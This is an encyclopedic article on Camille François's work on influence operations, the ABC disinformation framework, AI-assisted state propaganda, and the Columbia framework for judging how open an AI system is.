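# Camille François on openness in AI and trust and safety

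## Career and investigations of influence operations

Camille François is a researcher and technology executive who works on online safety, influence operations and open source AI. She is a professor of practice at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) and the founding president of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds open source software for protecting people online. François argues that disinformation investigators should look at who is behind a campaign and how those people behave, as well as at what they publish. She and her co-authors treat openness in AI as something that varies across the many parts of a system, so calling the whole system "open" or "closed" leaves out a lot. She also holds that openness can make AI safer, which many people who worry about the release of powerful models dispute. The argument about disinformation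 is largely her own, while the arguments about AI come mostly from co-written papers and group statements.

Trust and safety is the work of protecting the users of an online service from abuse such as fraud, harassment, child sexual exploitation and manipulation. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway the public while hiding who is behind it or how it works. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a wide range of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code.

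### Career

François's early work was on online conflict between states. In March 2014, as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society (now the Berkman Klein Center), she gave a talk called "A Roadmap to Cyberpeace". According to the centre, she returned in September 2015 to discuss a cybersecurity study for Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. At Google she was a principal researcher in Jigsaw, a unit that develops technology against threats such as censorship and online harassment.

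By 2018 she had moved to Graphika, a New York firm that maps social networks and investigates deceptive campaigns on them. As chief innovation officer she oversaw the firm's investigations and research, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page *Camille François*. While there, in 2019, she wrote the ABC framework for disinformation and testified to Congress about it. She then became a senior director at Niantic, the augmented reality company known for Pokémon Go, where she built the trust and safety function.

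François was on the faculty at SIPA by 2023 and has taught trust and safety and headed a programme on AI and democracy there. In 2024 she led the Columbia Convenings, two meetings with Mozilla on openness and safety in AI. ROOST launched in February 2025.

### French public missions

In 2022 the French government commissioned an inquiry into the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets or screens. The World Economic Forum credits François with leading the inquiry, which she carried out with the lawyer Adrien Basdevant and the computer scientist Rémi Ronfard. All three signed the report that October.

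President Emmanuel Macron launched a national consultation on news and information, the États généraux de l'information, in October 2023. François was one of five members of its steering committee. Bruno Patino, the head of the broadcaster Arte, chaired the committee. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists François as co-chair, and the Berkman Klein Center says she was appointed to "lead" the consultation, while the World Economic Forum and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics more accurately use "steer". The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, who also teaches at Columbia, helped to shape the results, and she and François travelled to Paris to discuss them with the public and the government.

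François's most recent appointment came in November 2026, when Macron named her and Jim Steyer, the founder of the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, to lead an independent presidential mission on toys that use AI to talk to children. According to the Institute of Global Politics' *French President Emmanuel Macron Appoints Columbia SIPA's Camille François* (2026), they are to examine the toys on sale and what researchers have already found, spell out which duties fall to toymakers and which to AI companies, and recommend safeguards. The division of responsibility matters in practice because a toymaker may buy a model that another company trained, and the toy's behaviour then depends on both firms' choices.

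The mission starts during a political argument over AI products for children. On 10 November Macron's office, the Élysée, published *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on safer AI for children that includes a commitment to independent research. On 4 December Journal de l'Economie's *Jouets dotés d'IA* (2026) reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, wanted sales of AI toys suspended because nobody had yet shown them to be harmless. Her call has no legal force. According to Journal de l'Economie, European rules that would cover the toys should apply in full only between 2028 and 2030, while New York and California have banned their manufacture and sale for five years. François and Steyer will therefore be proposing safeguards for products already on sale.

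### The Senate study of the Internet Research Agency

François's reputation as an investigator owes most to a study for the United States Senate. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts for the Russian government. After the 2016 presidential election, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence obtained data on IRA accounts from the platforms and passed it to outside analysts. *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, published on 17 December 2018, analysed this data. Philip Howard, Bharath Ganesh and Dimitra Liotsiou of the University of Oxford wrote it with John Kelly and François of Graphika.

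The data covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The team counted posts, advertisements and reactions each month and compared the peaks with events in American politics. They also sorted the advertisements by intended audience and mapped the links among the IRA's Twitter accounts. They depended on what the companies chose to hand over, and Google, which owns YouTube, supplied some of its evidence in a format that computers could not easily process. The data included only accounts that the companies had already traced to the IRA, so the totals are better read as a minimum.

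Howard and colleagues found that Facebook users shared IRA posts just under 31 million times and liked them almost 39 million times between 2015 and 2017. Instagram posts drew almost 185 million likes. Twenty of the 81 Facebook pages in the data received more than 99% of the engagement. Unpaid posts spread much further than advertisements. A second team working for the committee, from the security firm New Knowledge, counted about 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts in the material.

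These figures measure different things, and public discussion has often confused them. One user can share posts hundreds of times, so 31 million shares do not mean 31 million people. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that it estimated up to 126 million people might have had an IRA post in their feeds over two years, including those who scrolled past without reading.

The IRA built separate personas for separate audiences. Its staff used advertisements to draw people to pages organised around an identity, such as "Blacktivist" or "Being Patriotic", and then showed those followers ordinary posts. Conservative audiences saw posts about patriotism, guns and immigration, and later posts supporting Donald Trump. Black Americans saw posts about police violence and racial pride, and near the election, messages that encouraged them to stay at home or gave them wrong information about how to vote. Other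 pages were aimed at Muslim, Latino, and gay and lesbian audiences. The campaign continued after it was exposed, and Howard and colleagues found that activity on Facebook and Instagram rose substantially after the election, most of all on Instagram.

The study could not establish whether any of this changed a vote. The platforms' records showed what the IRA published and how users reacted, but the team did not know what those users believed beforehand or how they voted. Someone who liked a "Being Patriotic" post may already have been a committed Trump supporter for a year. To find an effect, a researcher needs the same people's opinions at two points in time and a record of what they saw in between.

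Eady, Paskhalis and four colleagues later assembled data of that kind for Twitter in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and, with the respondents' permission, linked the answers to the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed. They then tested whether people with more exposure to Russian accounts changed their views on policy, became more polarised or voted differently.

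They found no meaningful relationship with any of these. Exposure was also highly concentrated, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of it, and those who strongly identified as Republicans saw far more than others. Most of the people the IRA reached on Twitter were therefore already likely to vote for the candidate it favoured. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

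This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the belief that Russian tweets moved large numbers of voters, but it leaves some room for doubt. The most heavily exposed one per cent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to reveal much about such users. The study was observational, and people chose whom to follow. It did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA drew most of its engagement. About 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the presidency, and no survey of this size could detect a shift just large enough to change that result. Eady and colleagues warned against concluding that the wider Russian campaign had no effect, for instance on Americans' trust in their elections.

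In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that Russian trolls and hackers had probably helped to elect Trump. Much of her argument concerns Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which altered what American journalists covered and what moderators asked in the debates. A survey of exposure to tweets cannot test whether those leaks affected the vote. But Jamieson inferred their effect from the timing of events and earlier research on persuasion, without measuring individual voters. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the IRA ran a large deceptive campaign and that its Twitter arm had no detectable effect on opinions or votes. The campaign's effect on other platforms is unknown.

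### Secondary Infektion

Graphika investigated a second Russian operation, Secondary Infektion, without a Senate committee to obtain the data. In May 2019 Facebook removed 16 fake accounts that originated in Russia. Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, traced the accounts' stories and found scores of other fake accounts, posting in nine languages on more than 30 platforms. Graphika continued the investigation from November 2019 to May 2020 and found the operation on over 300 platforms, from Facebook and YouTube to discussion forums in Pakistan and Australia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Secondary Infektion* (2020). The name recalls "Operation Infektion", a Soviet campaign of the 1980s that spread the lie that the United States had created the virus behind AIDS.

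In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) attributed to the operation at least 2,500 pieces of content, posted in seven languages from 2014 into 2020. That is roughly one a day, a small output compared with the IRA's millions of tweets. Ukraine was the most frequent target, and the wider aim was to set Western countries against one another. The operators relied on forgeries, including a fabricated tweet in which Senator Marco Rubio appeared to accuse British authorities of spying on Trump.

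Most of the operators' accounts published once and then went silent, Courthouse News reported, which made the operators hard to trace. Investigators usually learn about a fake account from its history, including its friends, its habits and the hours it is active. An account with a single post has almost no such history, so Graphika had to match the stories, the forgeries and a recurring pattern in which new accounts planted a story on one site and promoted translations of it on others.

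The same caution made the operation largely ineffective as propaganda. Its new accounts had no followers, and almost none of the 2,500 items attracted noticeable engagement. The main exception was a set of leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, which the operators posted in late 2019 and which appear to have been genuine. Hardly anyone noticed them for weeks. Then the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, held them up at a press conference during the general election campaign, and they became national news. The leak had more effect than six years of forgeries, but a count of likes and shares on the original posts would not have shown this.

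Graphika concluded that the operators were Russian and persistent. Nimmo and colleagues also judged that they worked in parallel to the IRA and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with systematically different methods. But the team could not identify the organisation behind the campaign, as the Information Professionals Association's *New "Secondary Infektion" Report Traces Large-Scale Russian Information Operations Campaign* noted. The team also could not establish how the operators had obtained the trade documents.

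François was the second of the report's seven named authors and the executive responsible for all of Graphika's investigations. Ben Nimmo, the firm's director of investigations, was the lead author and presented the findings in an interview carried by the public radio station KNKX (2020). The report, like the Senate study, is therefore best treated as a team's work in which François had a senior part.

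## Judging disinformation by actors and behaviour as well as content

A moderator who saw only the content would have had little reason to remove an IRA post about patriotism, which broke no obvious rule, or the trade documents that Secondary Infektion leaked, which appear to have been genuine. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) addressed such cases by dividing disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, which became known as the ABC framework. François wrote the paper, dated 20 September 2019, for an international working group on content moderation and free expression. She argued that a campaign can deceive in these three ways, often at once, and that each needs different expertise and a different remedy, but she did not try to define disinformation.

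### The three letters

Manipulative actors take part in a campaign knowingly and hide their identity and purpose. François had in mind well-funded military, intelligence and political organisations. Her examples include Guccifer 2.0, a fake hacker persona used as a front by the GRU, and false identities traced to Iran's state broadcaster. Finding such actors is a job for cybersecurity specialists, sometimes with a government's help. Just before the 2018 midterm elections, for instance, American law enforcement tipped off Facebook, which blocked 115 accounts.

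The remedy is to keep the actor off the service, whatever it posts. Facebook did this in April 2018 when it removed pages solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them. But François pointed out that no major platform had a rule explicitly forbidding governments from running covert influence campaigns. Rules about actors are also hard to write. When Twitter stopped taking advertisements from state-controlled media in August 2019, it had to distinguish them from independent public broadcasters. François did not want to ban anonymous accounts, because a ban would silence vulnerable people and do little to stop an intelligence service.

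Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as networks of automated accounts, paid engagement and troll farms. Platforms are best placed to detect it because they hold the account records, and they use methods similar to those for catching spam. They can suspend the accounts or show their posts to fewer people. François also saw a role for consumer protection law, citing a California statute that forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote.

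Harmful content is the part of disinformation that any user can see. It includes false medical advice, hate speech or harassment amplified by a deceptive campaign, and manipulated media, from crude edits to deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings of real people. Platforms respond with content moderation. Most added warnings or fact-checks, while Pinterest banned anti-vaccination advice.

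### Why rules on content fall short

According to François, American public debate had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content. She thought governments chose content because it is the easiest part to see. An outsider can judge a post in seconds but can rarely tell who is behind it or whether 200 accounts are working together.

She gave two main reasons why rules on content alone fail. Legislators struggle to define categories such as "hate speech" or "violent extremism", and human rights law protects much of the speech they want to restrict. Removing posts also leaves the people and accounts that produced them in place.

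One of her cases shows how long it can take to establish who is behind a campaign. On 11 September 2014, a group of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical accident in Louisiana, using fake images and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts had coordinated to imitate local panic, and several more years passed before the platforms and the American government confirmed that the IRA ran them. A platform that waits to identify the actor may therefore wait for years, which is a practical reason to act on behaviour.

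François supported her argument with cases but did not measure whether removing networks for their behaviour reduces disinformation more than removing posts does. The idea of policing behaviour did not begin with her, as Facebook was already removing networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. Her framework organised existing practice and, according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*, informed the approach that many of the biggest technology companies took to the problem.

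### The 2019 testimony

On 26 September 2019 François testified at a U.S. House subcommittee hearing on online impostors and disinformation. Much of the hearing concerned deepfakes, and it began with one that the computer scientist Siwei Lyu had made of a congressman. François told the members that the most sophisticated operators she had seen tended to use authentic material against their targets. She encouraged them to find out how easy it was to buy a set of fake accounts, or an entire campaign.

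François asked the platforms for clearer rules, including a ban on covert manipulation by governments, more aggressive enforcement, and more openness about what they removed. She asked Congress for research funding, pressure on companies to share data, and use of existing law. Advertisers who pay for clicks from fake accounts, for example, might have a consumer protection claim. Representative Michael Waltz asked whether the United States should deter its adversaries by showing that it could interfere too. François pointed to the risk of escalation and favoured exposing campaigns, which makes them harder to run.

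François called data access "the hardest conversation on this topic". In a joint written statement, *Briefing for the United States House of Representatives*, Francois and Nimmo (2019) argued that the public record of even the best-documented campaign, Russia's in 2016, had serious gaps. The platforms had released little or nothing about the GRU. No data showed how often Russian operators had sent private messages to activists, campaign staff and journalists. Platforms might also have deleted many hateful IRA posts before anyone was looking for Russian trolls. François had helped to analyse the Senate's data, so she was also describing the limits of her own best-known study.

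She told the subcommittee that academics who study social media's effects on society and security specialists who trace a campaign need different records, and that both kinds of access must protect the ordinary users caught up in these networks. She did not ask for all the data to be made public. At the time, companies chose what to share, when, and in what format. Some of the releases were so hard to use that Graphika had built a searchable archive.

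The joint statement is weakest on whether the operations are effective. Francois and Nimmo treated the growing number of operations since 2016 as ample evidence that the methods work, but that growth is better evidence that sponsors believe they work. Eady and colleagues later found no detectable effect from the IRA's tweets.

### Fake Face Swarm

On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed a network that promoted The BL, short for "The Beauty of Life", a pro-Trump media outlet. The network had 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts (Gleicher, 2019, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*). About 55 million accounts, most of them outside the United States, followed at least one of the pages. The network, including its authentic accounts, spent less than $9.5 million on advertising.

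Graphika and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) had examined part of the network before the removal and called it "Operation Fake Face Swarm". They published their joint investigation as *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, 2019); François was not among the nine authors. Dozens of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile photographs. DFRLab (2019) described this as the first large-scale use of fake faces known to the investigators. Some accounts had been set up in batches minutes apart, and some posted through an automated tool. In several groups, every administrator was fake.

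According to Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, the actors were the Epoch Media Group, an American company, and people in Vietnam working on its behalf. An American publisher is free to promote its political opinions, so its identity alone was not a reason to remove the pages. The content was mostly memes and posts about impeachment, elections, trade and family values, the usual subjects of partisan media. Gleicher wrote that Facebook acted on the operators' behaviour, because they had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to pose as other people.

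The photographs are harder to classify. A synthetic face is content, and Congress had spent much of the September hearing on synthetic content. But the operators used the faces to make fake accounts look American, not to make anyone believe a claim about the faces themselves. A synthetic face had an advantage over a stolen photograph because an image search cannot find an original. In ABC terms, the operators used AI-generated content to support deceptive behaviour. The investigators could still recognise the network from the creation times, the automation and the accounts' almost exclusive focus on The BL.

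### Missing letters and platform discretion

In 2020 Alexandre Alaphilippe, writing for the American think tank Brookings, proposed adding a "D" for distribution to the framework, partly because of the spread of false health information during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic does expose a gap. Someone who sincerely believes in a false cure is not a manipulative actor and may use no deceptive technique, yet a platform's recommendation system can still show their post to millions. François had called such amplification "a core concern" in her paper, but she discussed it under deceptive behaviour. It fits poorly there, because a platform's software can amplify a post even when nobody is trying to deceive.

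Pamment, in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, used five letters, which stand for actors, behaviour, content, degree and effect. In its *ABCDE Framework*, the monitoring group Debunk.org explains that degree covers how far the content spread and which audiences it reached, while effect covers what impact it had and on whom. The five-letter version is sometimes attributed to François, including in EU DisinfoLab's *Disinformation glossary* (2023), but her paper has only the first three letters.

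Adding degree and effect helps investigators decide how much attention a campaign deserves. Secondary Infektion would score high on actors and behaviour, but almost all of its posts would score close to zero on degree. Effect is much harder to establish, and François told Congress that impact was "very difficult to rigorously quantify". A platform can remove a network of fake accounts without knowing its effect, so the three original criteria may be enough for enforcement, though perhaps not for research.

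A more serious objection is that judging behaviour gives platforms power that outsiders can't easily check. Anyone can read a deleted post and argue that it should have stayed up, but when a platform removes accounts for coordinated behaviour, most of the evidence is in its own records and outsiders have to take its word. Coordination is also normal in politics, where volunteers share slogans and post at agreed times. Some networks mix ordinary coordination with deception, as The BL's did when it used real local people's accounts alongside fake ones.

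Platforms can also use this discretion to do nothing. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, began reporting on The BL in October 2019 and identified hundreds of fake accounts in November. A week before the removal, Snopes asked in *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019) why Facebook was allowing the abuse. Gleicher credited an internal investigation that had "benefited from open source reporting", but did not explain the timing.

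François anticipated much of this objection. She called enforcement against deceptive behaviour opaque and argued that removing political accounts during elections calls for far more scrutiny than spam filtering receives. She thought platforms should explain which rules apply, what penalties exist, which teams and software find violations, and how users learn of a decision and appeal against it. She also mentioned people who break such rules in good faith. But she left these questions to the companies, and the framework does not oblige them to answer. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, now requires large platforms to give reasons for removals, handle complaints and open some data to vetted researchers, but it leaves them considerable freedom to decide what counts as deceptive behaviour.

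### Generative AI

In 2019 François treated AI-generated material as one more tool for people who already knew how to run a disinformation campaign. Mikie Sherrill, who chaired the House hearing, asked how bots and trolls might spread a convincing deepfake of a politician. François replied that an actor sophisticated enough to make one could also fake its amplification. In their statement, François and Nimmo said that deepfakes got the most attention, but that their impact depended on how they spread and who was behind them.

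Later that year, François sent her staff an email that began with reasonable worries about disinformation and democracy and then became increasingly strange. It was probably a demonstration of what text generators could do. *Spreading fake news in politics and business* (2020), an article about AI and propaganda, recounts the episode.

François made these statements about three years before ChatGPT was released, so they are a poor guide to what she thinks of current models. Her main projects since 2023 have dealt with openness in AI and safety tools. But her 2019 position can still be compared with what operators now do.

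OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They seem to have written much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI saw possible links to a successor of the network once run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who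 financed the IRA.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft the pitches to editors, and produce batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

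This fits François's 2019 view. A check on content would have struggled with sincere research by unwitting employees, or with articles that editors had accepted, because the deception lay in who was behind the work. The mass commenting, which was the most automated part, achieved the least. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In August it had banned Russian accounts promoting a similar front, a self-described "expert community" in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

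The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the same case, presenting it as proof of how easily states can exploit widely available AI. *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measured the growing presence of machine-written text in disinformation across several languages. But more machine-written propaganda does not necessarily mean more influence. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many had predicted from generative AI did not happen. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may not hold for later elections.

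OpenAI's account also has a blind spot of the kind François described to Congress, because the company can inspect only what people do with its own products. It has no record of what an operator does with an open-weight model on a private computer, and that operator may be using AI much more heavily than the two groups OpenAI caught.

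## What "open" means for an AI system

Developers often call an open-weight model "open source". The term comes from software, where its meaning is fairly settled, and it fits AI badly.

Programmers write source code as text that other programmers can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. An open source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. A foundation model also includes code, but reading it reveals little about how the model will answer a question, because the answer depends mostly on the weights, which nobody can read like a program.

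Developers disagree about which part of a model corresponds to source code. Some compare training to compilation, with the training data as the source and the weights as the compiled program, so releasing only the weights is like releasing an app without its code. Others reply that people routinely adapt models without the original data by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) reports both views without choosing between them, but gives an example that favours the first. If some of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent for its use, the developer has no simple way to remove it from the weights without retraining the model. Weights are therefore usually enough to adapt a model, but rebuilding it or tracing where its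 behaviour came from requires the data too.

### The first Columbia Convening

That paper came out of a one-day workshop of more than 40 people, held by Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics on 29 February 2024. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists the participants, who included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. Researchers came from EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, two nonprofits that train open models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who had co-written a critique of how large companies use the word "open", also took part. The list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most participants already favoured openness but disagreed about its form and extent.

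François led the work with Ayah Bdeir, then a senior adviser at Mozilla. The two had helped draft an open letter on AI safety the previous October. They wrote the post that introduced the convening and are the paper's two listed contacts. A working group prepared a background document to give participants the same survey of earlier research to start from.

Two Mozilla staff members wrote up the discussion in memos dated 27 March. Tiwari (2024), in *Policy Readout*, set out the benefits and drawbacks of opening each part of a system. Public datasets let outsiders look for bias, for example, but can expose personal information. Public safeguards are easier to test but also easier to bypass. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, sorted existing definitions of openness into gradients, scores and yes-or-no tests. Marda also noted that some benefits depend on several parts together, since a researcher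 trying to reproduce a result may need the code, data and weights.

Basdevant and colleagues posted their paper on 17 May 2024. François is listed second among its 16 authors, who include LeCun and Maffulli, so its positions are the group's.

### The framework

The authors started from four tenets. Anyone judging openness should examine the whole system as well as the model. Openness takes different forms, which need different names, such as "open data" and "open weights". The field needs more agreement on the benefits, risks and methods of opening each part of a system. Safety must be a core consideration, and it depends on where and how people use a model as well as on the model.

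The model stack consists of datasets, code and weights. Pretraining data, often a huge snapshot of the web, gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning data prepares it for particular tasks such as conversation, and preference data records which of several answers people preferred. Developers then use evaluation data to test the result. Researchers who have the pretraining data can measure how much hate speech a model learned from, and those who have the preference data can see what the developer rewarded. To repeat a test fairly, they also need the exact prompts, because even spacing and punctuation can change a model's score.

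The code covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference (running the finished model). Basdevant and colleagues also count the model's architecture and supporting libraries as code. Data preparation code shows outsiders what the developer filtered out. Training code lets them retrain the model on other data, and shared inference code has already made models cheaper to run.

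Developers can release several kinds of weights. Base weights come from pretraining, and other developers can adapt them to new languages or tasks. Researchers can also use them to study a model's internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, and they help researchers study how a model's abilities develop. A developer may also release fine-tuned weights, compressed weights that need less computing power, and the weights of reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

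The system stack adds an infrastructure layer below the model, such as chips, storage, drivers and machine learning software, and a product layer above it. The product layer includes the interface, the output settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds to users' messages) and records of how people use the service. A company can build a chatbot on an open model, then add a secret system prompt and a private filter. If the chatbot refuses a request, users cannot tell whether the model, the prompt or the filter caused the refusal.

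Documentation, safeguards and licensing are attributes that apply across both stacks. They are kept separate from the parts they describe, so a model's weights are one item and the licence on those weights is another. A developer may license the data differently from the weights, or document one much better than the other. Other developers can learn from good documentation where the data came from and which uses the model was designed for. If a safeguard model is public, outside testers can look for abuse that it misses.

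Marda's readout still listed guardrails among the artifacts. The May paper treated safeguards as an attribute instead, and the Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* singled this out as an important feature of the paper. The change makes sense because a developer can add safeguards at any level, from filtering the training data to checking the finished answer.

The journal version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2026), keeps the descriptive approach and still sets no list of requirements. The clearest change in the introduction is a new emphasis on "shared nomenclature", meaning terms that researchers, developers, policymakers and civil society groups all use in the same way. The Institute of Global Politics' summary, *Openness as Antidote* (2026), also adds governance to the things that can be more or less open. Mark Surman of Mozilla,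 a co-author, describes openness as a gradient in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026). For example, a system can have open weights and closed training data.

Even the institute's own summary merges two of the three artifacts, explaining training data as "the code used to train and operate systems".

### Two releases compared

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a clear case of open weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes far more with its OLMo models. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the first OLMo, in February 2024, came with its full datasets, training and evaluation code, training logs and more than 500 checkpoints. The institute took the same approach with OLMo 3 in November 2025.

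| Part | gpt-oss | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Closed | Open |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Closed | Open |
| Training code | Closed | Open |
| Inference code | Open | Open |
| Base weights | Closed | Open |
| Checkpoints | Closed | Open |
| Final weights | Open, in compressed form | Open |
| Documentation | Model card with test results, but little about the data | Detailed report on data, training and tests |
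| Safeguards | Safety training, with the examples closed | Safety training, with the examples open |
| Licence on the weights | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

OLMo 3 and gpt-oss are both released under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that permits commercial use and modification, so someone who looked only at the licence would rate them as equally open. A small company could use either model to run a chatbot on its own computers. A researcher checking whether a test question was in the training data can search for it in OLMo 3's data, but has to guess from the model's answers with gpt-oss.

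The difference can disappear at the system level. Users of either download still need chips to run the model, and the licence lets a company put either one in a product whose other parts are secret.

### Definitions that set a threshold

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies if its terms let people use, study, modify and share it, the same four freedoms that the programmer Richard Stallman set out for free software. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises the definition as requiring the developer to release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. gpt-oss fails this test because OpenAI has published neither the training code nor a detailed account of the data. OLMo 3 should pass, as an earlier OLMo did when the OSI tried out its definition.

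The case for a yes-or-no test is that some decisions depend on whether a system counts as open. A public body that promises to buy only open source AI has to know which products qualify. So does a regulator, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open source models from certain documentation duties. If a model is described as ten parts, each open to a different degree, the regulator still has to decide whether the company gets the exemption.

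The OSI's definition is a compromise. It accepts a description of the training data in place of the data, which lets models qualify even if they were trained on material the developer cannot lawfully share, such as medical records. Anyone who regards the training data as the source code will find this too lenient. The OSI has still kept version 1.0. It supported calls for more open American models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), and in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) it referred to "open-weight and Open Source AI" as separate categories.

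*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a ranking instead. It distinguishes completeness (which parts a developer has released) from openness (whether the licences allow free use), two questions that the word "open" tends to blur. In these terms, gpt-oss has open weights but is a very incomplete release. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the minimum needed to use a model. The next, Open Tooling, adds more of the code and tools, and the highest, Open Science, requires every component under an open licence.

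A ranking gives developers a reason to publish one more part even if they will never publish everything. It can also rate a generous release low because of an unusual licence. White and colleagues counted EleutherAI's GPT-J as open because of its Apache licence. They classed BLOOM, which a large international group of researchers built in public, as "source-available" because its licence forbids certain harmful uses, though someone studying how developers train a model might well learn more from BLOOM.

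In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), the engineer Parth Nobel and the legal scholars Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma object to treating openness as a single yes-or-no property. They divide AI into eight components, each with its own range of openness. Their list overlaps with the Columbia framework but adds operational control and the people who do the work. They argue that lawmakers who see only "open" and "closed" are more likely to consider banning open models outright. Their example is California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024. They say developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have complied with it, because nobody can update or withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

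Nobel and colleagues found the same pattern in existing policy. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration dealt almost entirely with weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan more or less equated "open source" with "open weight". Nobel and colleagues proposed adjusting the openness of each component through liability, competition, intellectual property and trade law, and through government support. This gives lawmakers more options than a ban or an exemption, but it also gives them many more decisions to make, because they still have to decide, yes or no, whether each component triggers a given duty.

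### When people cannot use what is public

All these definitions begin with what a developer releases. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, argued that this can be a poor guide to what people can actually do. A licence may allow anyone to modify a model's weights, but if fine-tuning takes more computing power than most people can afford, few will. Export controls and the price of chips can cause such a "failure of openness" even when the developer has published everything it promised.

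They illustrated the problem with an invented case, in which an organisation releases a language model for a minority dialect with its data, code, weights and permissive licences. The speakers may still get little from it, because they may not know that "open source" means they can change the model, or may lack the staff to maintain it after the first year. Paris and Rismani borrowed their method from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions among people, machines and institutions. They recommended assessing openness for a particular audience, before the release and over time. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum whose members run models on their own computers, similarly criticises existing frameworks for overlooking the people who adopt and adapt models.

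The point about cost is hard to dispute, and Basdevant and colleagues had themselves warned that expensive hardware could leave power with well-funded labs even when models are open. But cost works less well as a test of whether a model is open source. Developers cannot control the price of chips, and a model should not stop being open source because that price has doubled. Paris and Rismani also offered no measurements, so their paper shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

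### The missing threshold

The Columbia framework sets no threshold for openness, so a company can publish almost nothing and still describe its product as "open" in some respect without contradicting the framework. White and colleagues described openwashing, in which developers market models as open source but release them under restrictive licences. They also cited a finding that about 65% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence.

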